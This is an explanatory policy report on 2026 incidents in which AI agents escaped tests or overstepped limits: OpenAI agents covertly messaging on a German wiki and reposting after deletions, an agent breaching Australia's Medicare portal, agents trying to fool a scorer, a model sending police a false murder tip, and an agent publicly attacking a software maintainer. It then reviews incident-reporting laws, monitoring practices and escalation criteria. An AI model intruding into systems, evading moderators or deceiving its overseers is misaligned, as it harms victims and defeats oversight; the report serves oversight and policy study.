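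When an outside group tests a model, the tester has the live records and the developer can change the model, so each may expect the other to contact the victim. Anthropic has since asked testers who use its models with reduced safeguards to follow practices it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Such an agreement could also specify who must notify the victim.

### The German wiki

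In June, moderators of a German wiki for software developers began deleting pages that OpenAI's agents were using to exchange messages. One agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. According to Fortune, the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. The outside researchers who studied the case inferred from this that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down, which is plausible, though the evidence is circumstantial.

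The researchers made the episode public on 4 September, after rebuilding the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They found about 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour. It added that the industry had no clear standard for this, as Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reported.

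The moderators could delete pages without knowing who was writing them. Working out how large the activity was and whose it was required people with the time and skill to study thousands of deleted posts, and a wiki that had kept its edit history.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

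Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, had not noticed it. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address for members of the public to report security problems. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, until staff did their daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and the government told the public on 24 September.

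Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI could have warned the agency about the open flaw first and sent the rest later, although a company searching billions of records does need time to rule out false alarms. After the July outage, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the affected software, about a flaw within a day of opening its investigation.

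The email may have slowed the response. It described a "security vulnerability", the usual subject of messages to that inbox, although it also explained that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read files. Security staff treated the report as a flaw to check and repair. An intrusion by a foreign company's agent also raises legal and diplomatic questions, but the people who could deal with those did not yet know about the intrusion.

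TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the delay from the breach to the email as 84 days. The correct figure is 83, as the article mixes an American date for the breach, 18 June, with an Australian date for the email. Counting from OpenAI's discovery, the delay was 29 days. Critics will naturally quote the longer delay and the company the shorter one, and both are correct because they count from different events.

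Early official accounts also needed correcting. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that in September the deputy prime minister described the agent's contact with three other government sites as entirely normal. But according to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

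### A false murder tip and other Anthropic cases

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reported that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. The police learned of it from Anthropic and then found it in their records.

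Anthropic discovered on 28 September that its model had sent a false homicide tip and notified the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The company published its own report two days later. The police referred to a "two-month delay", though 81 days had passed since the model sent the tip.

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the model's instructions, which barred it from logging in, creating accounts or entering personal data but did not forbid submitting forms. The agent may have broken no explicit limit, and it did almost no harm. A definition of "incident" that required either a broken limit or harm could exclude the case, even though a false tip that got through might have sent detectives after an innocent person.

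Anthropic also reported that a model had submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before doing so. The company did not name the website. Anderson writes that Anthropic notified every agency involved and briefed the White House.

Some of Anthropic's other cases were more serious. In late July the company disclosed three intrusions into real systems, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. The scan had missed a separate batch of transcripts. A wider search turned up a fourth intrusion, from January, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

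### The delays compared

The next table puts the main cases side by side. A dash marks a missing date, and Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| Case | Event | First detection | Who detected it | Notice to the affected party | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | About 13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July (by Hugging Face), 21 July (by OpenAI) |
| UK institute's test | July | By 4 August | The institute | – | By 4 August |
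| German wiki | By June | June | The wiki's moderators | – | 4 September (by outside researchers) |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI | 10 September | 24 September (by the government) |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic | 7 October | 9 October |
| Unnamed government website | – | – | Anthropic | By 10 October | 9 October |

Three cases have enough dates to show where the time went.

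| Days | Hugging Face | Medicare | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the event until anyone detected it | 2 | 54 | 72 |
| From the event until the developer knew its agent was responsible | 9 | 54 | 72 |
| From then until it told the affected party | 0 | 29 | 9 |
| From the event until that notice | 9 | 83 | 81 |
| From that notice until the public knew whose agent it was | 1 | 14 | 2 |

Australia waited 83 days for notice and Philadelphia waited 81. OpenAI notified Australia 29 days after discovering the incident there, and Anthropic notified Philadelphia 9 days after discovering its incident. The rest of each wait passed before the company knew about the incident. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the 29 and 9 days, so faster detection would have saved more time.

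The Hugging Face figures look good partly because they count from the first day of the intrusion. OpenAI notified Hugging Face nine days after that, which was about eight weeks after a team first saw agents on the message board in late May.

### Matching a victim with an agent

Hugging Face, the wiki's moderators and the outside testers noticed trouble on systems they were running. Developers found the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, and Anthropic's four intrusions, by reviewing old records. No developer is known to have caught its agent inside somebody else's system in time to stop it, though OpenAI's staff may have stepped in during the wiki incident.

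Hugging Face knew what had happened to it but not who was responsible. A developer reading its own logs knows whose agent was involved, but has to work out whether the target was a real organisation, and which one. Irregular's model attacked a real website while treating it as part of an exercise, so its reasoning would not have alerted a reader to the mistake. Attribution is therefore quick once the victim's and developer's records are compared, but it is delayed because there is nowhere to compare them. In the Hugging Face case, the two companies made the comparison by accident. A shared service could let victims submit the network addresses and account names they had found, and let developers check them against their own.

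Signed requests would have solved part of the problem. If Anthropic's test agents had signed their requests with a scheme such as Web Bot Auth, the police could have traced the false tip to the company on the day it arrived. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked through other people's accounts and computers, so a signature requirement would probably have identified the wrong party or nobody.

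There was also no agreed place to send a report. OpenAI used a customer contact for Hugging Face and a public mailbox for Australia, while Anthropic went to each agency and the White House. Apart from its notice to Hugging Face, OpenAI's quickest notice to an outsider went to JFrog. Software companies have long had a routine for receiving reports of flaws, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which government office to tell first. There is no such routine for telling an organisation that an agent has been inside its systems, whatever the law may require.

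### What limited the damage

Ordinary precautions stopped both the false tip and the malicious code. The tip went to a spam folder, and a maintainer wouldn't approve the code. Neither defence depended on knowing that an AI was involved. Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its systems six days before OpenAI's decisive alert. In all three cases, the defenders relied on systems under their own control, as the criterion of control would recommend, and didn't have to wait for a developer or a government.

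The companies also cooperated quickly once they knew they had a common problem. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link and told the public a day later. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the main model involved. It could do this because the model, unlike an open-weight one, was still on its own computers.

Developers' searches of their own records also helped. Without them, Services Australia might still have an open flaw and not know that anyone had used it. But these searches began late. OpenAI started its wide review after the Hugging Face intrusion had made headlines, so one company's detection of an attack led indirectly to the discovery of others that were months old.

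### Why the cases cannot be counted

The table above can include only disclosed cases, and several of them nearly went undisclosed. The wiki episode became public because outsiders rebuilt deleted pages. Anthropic's January intrusion was in a batch of transcripts that the first scan missed. The company found three intrusions in 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 47,000. This is not an incident rate for AI agents, because the transcripts came from hacking tests with reduced safeguards and the number found depended on how widely the company looked.

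Victims and developers also rarely detected the same event. Hugging Face is the clearest case in which both raised an alarm for their own reasons. When two independent searches of the same area find mostly different things, there is usually a good deal that neither has found. The small overlap here makes it unlikely that most incidents are known, but it can't support an estimate of the total because the two searches were not independent. Hosts tend to notice noisy attacks, while developers' reviews can find quiet ones.

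The legal risks of publicity may keep other cases hidden. After the Hugging Face incident, a non-profit group sued OpenAI, which says the case has no merit. Australia is considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime. Both responses may be justified, but a company that never searches its logs will find nothing it has to disclose, and it will look safer on a public list of incidents than one that searches thoroughly.

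The known cases also come from the part of AI where oversight is easiest. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the models on computers they or their partners controlled, recorded what the agents did, and could afford to search the records. If a hobbyist's downloaded model had sent the false tip to Philadelphia, the message would probably still be in the spam folder, and nobody would know an AI had written it.

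## Reporting rules and what they caught

No AI law required OpenAI to warn Services Australia, or Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip. The European Union and California had laws on reporting AI incidents in force throughout 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois will take effect on 1 January 2027. But these laws require developers to inform a government office, which might not tell the victim, and they apply only to very serious events.

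### Four laws

The American laws cover "frontier developers", who have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires the providers of such models to report serious incidents.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
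|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment (Article 3(49)) | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | Closely follows the other states |
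| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| How fast | "Without undue delay" | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
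| Maximum fine | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists the four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
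- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

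New York's current text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats this list almost word for word but starts the deadline earlier. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators insisted on a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report that begins once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. OpenAI said it stayed silent about Medicare for a month because it was still validating the facts. A company could not wait for certainty before reporting an incident that met New York's definition.

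Every frontier developer in California and New York must report incidents, but under these laws only "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, can be fined for failing to do so.

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), starting in 2028. Auditors must have no financial conflicts, and developers must publish a redacted version of each audit within 30 days of receiving it (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

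The EU's "without undue delay" is vaguer than any of the American deadlines, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific limits. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

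Article 73 of the Act requires companies that sell finished "high-risk" AI products, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident happened. They have at most 15 days, or ten after a death and two after serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for many systems. Article 73 will cover few incidents until those rules apply.

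### What officials learned in 2026

California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion fell below their threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. Nobody died, and no one has suggested damage near $1 billion. The closest reporting category is deception, because the agents were trying to fool OpenAI's automatic scorer, but that category also requires evidence of a higher risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition the three states share.

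California may have received reports that outsiders don't know about, because SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law. California's first yearly summary, with the companies' names removed, is due from January 2027, and New York's first is due a year later. Until then, nobody outside the offices that receive the reports can tell how many either law has produced, if any.

The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that, at the end of July, European Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their agents' intrusions before making them public. The EU's AI Office could not yet fine anyone because its enforcement powers began on 2 August. In September the Commission confirmed that it had also received a report from OpenAI on the German wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new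 incident of OpenAI's takeover* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying officials were following the matter closely.

It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report either event. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Hugging Face intrusion was a "serious incident", because it caused none of the harms in Article 3(49). The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Article 55 also applies only to models on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI never released the internal model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

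In October, a Commission official said that the Act does not apply during testing but begins to apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A company could challenge this broad reading in court. Under this reading, a developer's duties would begin when it loses control of its model, which is when it may know least about what the model is doing.

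### Where the EU investigation stands

As of 6 December 2026, the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation of Anthropic or OpenAI. Fischer and Presta and several news outlets wrote in the autumn that one had begun, but they were describing requests for information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported the same Commission position in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

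The AI Office can demand documents and information from model providers, evaluate a model itself, and order changes or restrict the model's sale. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as designed to escalate in that order. More than four months after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, the office is still at the first step. The unit responsible had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to The Next Web.

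The Commission's requests could still reveal incidents that no reporting rule has. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred and which had affected European companies, and received the replies on 24 November. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that providers can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company that would not have volunteered a minor incident therefore risks a fine by leaving it out of its reply.

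If formal proceedings open, late reporting may not be the main charge. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, although the Act exempts research activities. That charge would avoid the question of what counts as a serious incident, leaving companies no clearer about what to report next time.

### The ten federal practices

The United States has no federal law that clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts. On 16 October 2026, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. The table is based on the summary in the National Law Review.

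| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Trained staff and plans | Give agents as little access as possible; start a run only once leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Test and protect the monitors | Plant traps that reveal an agent outside its limits; keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Keep and analyse evidence; 6. Stop the activity | Save model weights and blocked actions; pause similar agents |
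| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Inform the public | Warn organisations that the agent only passed through |

Several of the practices address mistakes from the summer. If OpenAI had replayed the July incident before restarting its tests, it might have seen that the repair was not enough. The agencies also advise checking the evidence with models from a different family than the one under investigation, whereas the outside investigators at OpenAI had relied on a model that took part in the attack. The eighth practice fills the largest gap in the laws, since Article 55 and the California and New York texts don't require a developer to tell an organisation that its agent broke in.

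The agencies define a control incident as "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's explicit or implicit limits. The false murder tip would therefore probably qualify, even though the model's instructions did not forbid submitting forms. A near miss must have created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Neither definition requires harm to anyone outside the company.

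"Uninstructed" excludes anything that an attacker directed. If someone hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, or builds a secret trigger into a model, the agencies treat the result as instructed. The distinction is useful because uninstructed failures call for changes to the agent, while instructed ones call for better defences against outsiders. But the person who first notices the damage usually can't tell which it was. Hugging Face knew within days that AI agents had attacked it, but it could not have known whether anybody had ordered the attack. The corrupted tool server that Reid and colleagues describe, where hidden instructions spread to agents at dozens of organisations, would not count as a control incident and would have to reach officials as a cybersecurity report.

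Companies that follow the ninth practice send voluntary reports to the NSA and to a NIST centre called CAISSI. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in November that CAISSI had no permanent leader, had a budget of $10 million a year and had stopped publishing its research. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. A company might hesitate to send such an office a frank account of a failure. NIST plans further guidance on sharing information about AI incidents, but MeriTalk notes that NIST's road map sets no deadlines.

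The October practices may gain legal force indirectly. The National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. New York's law would also let the state accept a federal guidance document in place of its own reporting rule if the document is at least as strict. A company that chose this route and then departed from the guidance would violate state law. The October practices would probably need a firm reporting deadline to qualify.

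### White House demands and the promised audits

The White House took a harder tone than the agencies. In early October, Anthropic disclosed that a test model had filed forms on a live government website, which turned out to be the State Department's. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications after a practice version of the form failed to load. The White House task force on AI, called the Super Intelligence Force after the administration's term for AI, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step.

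UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of how the government would check compliance or punish companies that don't report incidents. The task force has asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for companies to report breaches and other incidents. Until companies know which events to report and by when, compliance depends mostly on their wish to stay on good terms with the administration.

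The audits come from a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments that six AI companies signed on 29 September. Fischer and Presta list the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes layers of checks that include internal controls, a team to make sure they work, and an independent outside auditor. President Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing".

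Audits could help with the delays of 2026, most of which came before the developer had noticed anything. An auditor could ask how long a company takes to search its own logs, or plant a test event and see whether the monitors find it. A reporting deadline doesn't check either of these things. But an auditor the developer chooses and pays has some of the same reasons to be tactful as the investigators OpenAI invited in.

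### GovAI's seven recommendations

The public learned of the year's incidents from companies, victims, government testers and independent researchers, and GovAI takes this as a sign that the existing rules have important gaps. Its brief recommends that policymakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
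4. require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports;
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two recommendations would have different effects in the US and the EU. American state laws already cover internal use, and the reporting forms in California and New York must include a question about it. But most internal events fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident, so adding near misses is more important there. In the EU, it is unclear whether the rules cover unreleased models, so the second recommendation would change more.

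An independent investigation is the most demanding of the seven, and the EU does not require one. A mandatory investigation could have covered the May message boards, which fell outside the terms of the review that OpenAI invited. The brief limits the requirement to sufficiently serious events, but someone would still have to decide which events qualify before knowing what happened.

### The case for a safe harbour

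Hoefer points out that a good incident report records what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. These details help other developers avoid the same failure, but they could equally help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove that the company was at fault.

State law makes the problem worse. New York's office must consider passing incident reports to the Attorney General, who can sue for penalties under the same law. In Illinois, the reports go straight to the Attorney General, who alone enforces the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Exemption from public records laws keeps a report from journalists and competitors, but not from the official who can punish the company. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review note that the federal practices do not mention legal privilege, and suggest putting investigations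 under a lawyer's direction where appropriate so that the results stay protected. The same federal practices encourage companies to share timelines and transcripts with victims.

The size of the legal risk is uncertain. Fischer and Presta think companies are mostly not responsible when their agents hack someone, because the main American computer-crime law requires proof of intentional access. If that is right, criminal charges are a smaller threat than Hoefer's warning implies. However, a candid report might give a prosecutor evidence that staff knew what an agent was doing and let it continue. Lawsuits and regulators' fines also don't always depend on intent.

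A safe harbour could bar officials from using a prompt report as evidence against the company that filed it, or reduce the fine for an incident that the company reported itself. Critics could reasonably object that a reckless developer could then protect itself just by filing a report. One answer is to protect only the report, so that the company can still be held liable for its conduct. The hotel in the invented case could still sue over its lost bookings, using its own records, and a company that concealed the incident before reporting it would get no protection.

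Jurisdiction is a harder limit, because California can promise not to use a report in its own proceedings but can't stop the Australian police from opening a case or a German court from hearing one. The companies most likely to have a serious incident operate in all these places, so they would judge the risk of reporting by the weakest protection among them. SB 53 already bars developers from punishing certain safety staff for warning the authorities about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law.

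OpenAI and Anthropic published embarrassing accounts in 2026 without any safe harbour, so fear of liability does not silence every company. But we can't tell from the record whether it silenced others, because companies that published nothing are missing from it. The pilot GovAI proposed could help test this. If reports arrived sooner and described more internal mistakes in places with a safe harbour than in places without one, that would be some evidence that legal fear had been holding companies back.

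### Too many reports, and small developers

Reports of near misses could overwhelm the offices that receive them. OpenAI's review of its old records covered billions of runs. If one run in a million produced a near miss, a single company would file 1,000 reports for every billion runs. Officials would have to find the few that matter, as a company's security staff do with their alerts.

Developers could instead report minor events in batches. Large developers already send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and could include near misses in them. However, batching would delay some reports that turn out to be important. When OpenAI's staff saw agents using an improvised message board in late May, it probably looked minor, and a quarterly summary might have reached officials only after the attack on Hugging Face. A developer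 could reduce this risk by reporting immediately when a near miss repeats or involves somebody else's system.

California's legislators also wanted to avoid burdening smaller developers behind the frontier, so SB 53 lets them report incidents voluntarily. The legislators accepted that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation. Reports in California and New York are short, requiring a date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use. Searching logs and judging whether an event qualifies takes far more work, and GovAI's wider definitions would add to it. The law could require small developers to report incidents they discover, but require only large developers to search for them. This would spare small developers most of the work, but incidents they didn't notice would go unreported.

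Revenue is an imperfect guide to who can cause harm. A hobbyist who retrains an open-weight model has little revenue and has used far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the American laws do not treat the hobbyist as a frontier developer, even if the original was a frontier model. The retrained copy may have lost the safeguards that the original developer tested.

### Several regimes at once

Suppose an agent from a large American developer escapes a test in March 2027 and disables a German hospital's network, and a patient dies. The developer would have to report to California, New York, two offices in Illinois and the EU's AI Office, with deadlines ranging from 72 hours to 15 days. It might also send voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA, along with whatever the White House process eventually requires. New York gives developers the option of following a federal rule, but this would not shorten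 the list because the company would still have to send the state a copy.

Duplicate reporting does not add much work where the forms match, since much of one report could be reused in the others. It also gives several offices a chance to act, but they have no duty to compare the reports they receive. New York's office may choose to pass reports to other governments, and California's officials have similar freedom. The required fields would not help much in matching reports of the same incident either. OpenAI and Hugging Face recognised that they were investigating the same attack from passwords, a service address and a storage account, and the forms in California and New York need not ask for any of these. New York's office could add such fields by regulation.

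California, New York and Illinois share one definition, so an event that falls below California's threshold will usually fall below the other two states' thresholds as well. New York and Illinois add earlier notice, and Illinois also adds audits. Of the schemes in force, the voluntary federal practices are the most likely to catch something the states miss.

Many parties that could notice an incident have no duty to report it. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion first, and none of the four AI laws required it to tell anyone, because it was the victim and had not trained the model. The state laws also put no such duty on companies that rent out servers, run tool registries or deploy somebody else's model.

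All three states let members of the public report incidents. In California and New York, officials must review reports from developers but *may* choose whether to review those from the public. A member of the public must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which requires knowing that a frontier model was involved. The moderators of the German wiki could not have known this while they were deleting pages. The Commission has opened confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026), but the moderators were neither employees nor users.

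In the invented case of hotel D, the travel agency and the hobbyist did not train a frontier model, the hosting website has no duty to report, and the original developer doesn't know about the 400 deleted bookings. The hotel could fill in California's form, but it doesn't know that an AI agent was responsible, and the loss is far below the threshold. Even if all twelve hotels reported, officials would not have to read the reports.

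## Tests of escalation criteria against past incidents

An office that receives an incident report has to decide whether to pass it on. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) proposed a rule for deciding when an incident needs a response from several countries. They studied the European and Californian laws alongside reporting systems in health, finance, cybersecurity and other fields, listed 27 possible considerations, and reduced them to eight criteria. They then tested the criteria on ten real incidents to find where the rule failed.

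### Eight questions in a fixed order

An assessor answers the criteria as a series of questions and stops at the first one that settles the outcome. An outcome of "escalate" triggers an international response, while "alert" gives other countries information or help. "Discard" means no international action is needed, though a national authority may still act.

1. **Cause.** Did an AI system help cause the incident? The assessor also records how confident the answer is, and discards the incident only after a reasonably confident no.
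2. **Scope.** Does the incident belong to an excluded field, such as military use? As written, the framework excludes none.
3. **Immediate danger.** Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken a dangerous model's weights, with no confirmation that they are contained? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down? A single yes means escalate, even if no harm has occurred yet.
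4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a cause with a recent one? "Recent" means about 30 days for a shared model or component, 60 for a similar use or group of victims, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models. The assessor treats related incidents as one.
5. **Severity.** Has any of ten types of harm reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")? If so, escalate.
6. **Spread.** Is there confirmed harm in two or more countries? If so, escalate. If harm is still spreading across a border, escalate when containing it requires action abroad or when the harm is irreversible, and otherwise send an alert.
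7. **Permanent damage.** Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. **Near miss.** Did someone narrowly avert an event of level 4 or 5, and could the same fault affect other developers or countries? If so, send an alert. If not, discard.

To judge permanent damage, the assessor considers whether anyone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its data and weights, and repair wider effects such as lost public trust. For each of these four stages, the assessor estimates, from 0 to 1, the share of the change that nobody can undo. If a hotel could restore 300 of 400 deleted bookings, the share would be 0.25. Early estimates are unreliable, so the assessor uses the worst figure consistent with the evidence and lowers it if later evidence supports doing so.

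### One incident through every question

In February 2026, an AI coding agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent researched them and published a blog post accusing them of bias and "gatekeeping". The researchers could not establish who ran the agent or which model it used.

They were highly confident that an AI system had caused the incident, and found it in scope. They saw no immediate danger, because the agent had stayed within its environment and its developer could still intervene. They knew of no related incident. They rated the harm, which was to one person's reputation, at level 2 or 3. They judged that it wasn't spreading across borders and that the irreversible part of it had no consequences abroad. The near-miss question produced an alert, because retaliation against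 people who supervise agents could become severe if many agents did it.

Two of these answers are doubtful. Nobody can confirm that the developer is able to intervene if nobody knows who the developer is. The agent also published its post, so nothing was averted. An alert seems sensible, but the researchers had to interpret the near-miss question loosely to reach that result.

The question about the developer's control works less well for open-weight models. The developer can never shut down a downloaded copy, so assessors who read the question literally would escalate every incident involving one, including the invented case of the 400 deleted hotel bookings. Asking whether the deployer can shut the copy down would avoid this, but assessors would first have to find the deployer.

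### The ten results

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Spread to at least 12 countries |
| Researchers found an open database at Moltbook, the social network for agents, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
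| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of risk such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Spread, with irreversible harm |
| An agent attacked a software maintainer's reputation | Alert | Near miss |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
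| OpenAI allegedly did not tell police about violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-made news | Escalate | Combined severity |
| A linked network planted false stories for AI models to absorb in training | Escalate | Combined severity |

The last two rows overlap, because the planted stories were part of the Russian campaign. The five escalations therefore cover four separate affairs.

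Discarding the Israeli case contradicts the framework's rule that no field is excluded. Gomez and colleagues estimate that the case would otherwise have reached level 5, the highest severity in the set. They suggest referring such cases to another body and at least recording them. They also give conflicting accounts of which question flagged the Grok case. In one passage they credit the severity question, but in their detailed results the combined harm reached only level 3 and the question about spread flagged the case.

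### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues also used the cases to look for faults in existing laws. Their full report describes three patterns that lead to missed incidents, and a shorter version adds a fourth, treating continuing harm as a single event.

Some rules require escalation only after a confirmed death or injury, which may be too late. A developer may discover that someone has stolen a model's weights but never see what the thief does with them. Gomez and colleagues would escalate at once if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. They illustrate the problem with the Canadian shooting. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account but did not alert the police because the chats did not meet its threshold for a credible and imminent risk. Their own framework would not have led to a warning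 either, because it excludes the case at the question about cause.

Judging incidents one at a time hides harm that builds up across them. A single Grok image might rate level 2 or 3, and no single user was responsible for the thousands that appeared each hour.

Other thresholds can't be measured in time. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Someone would have to list those laws, decide what counts as a breach of each one, and find a sign of each breach in the company's data before an engineer could test for it during an emergency. Gomez and colleagues want regulators and companies to agree on measurable substitutes beforehand.

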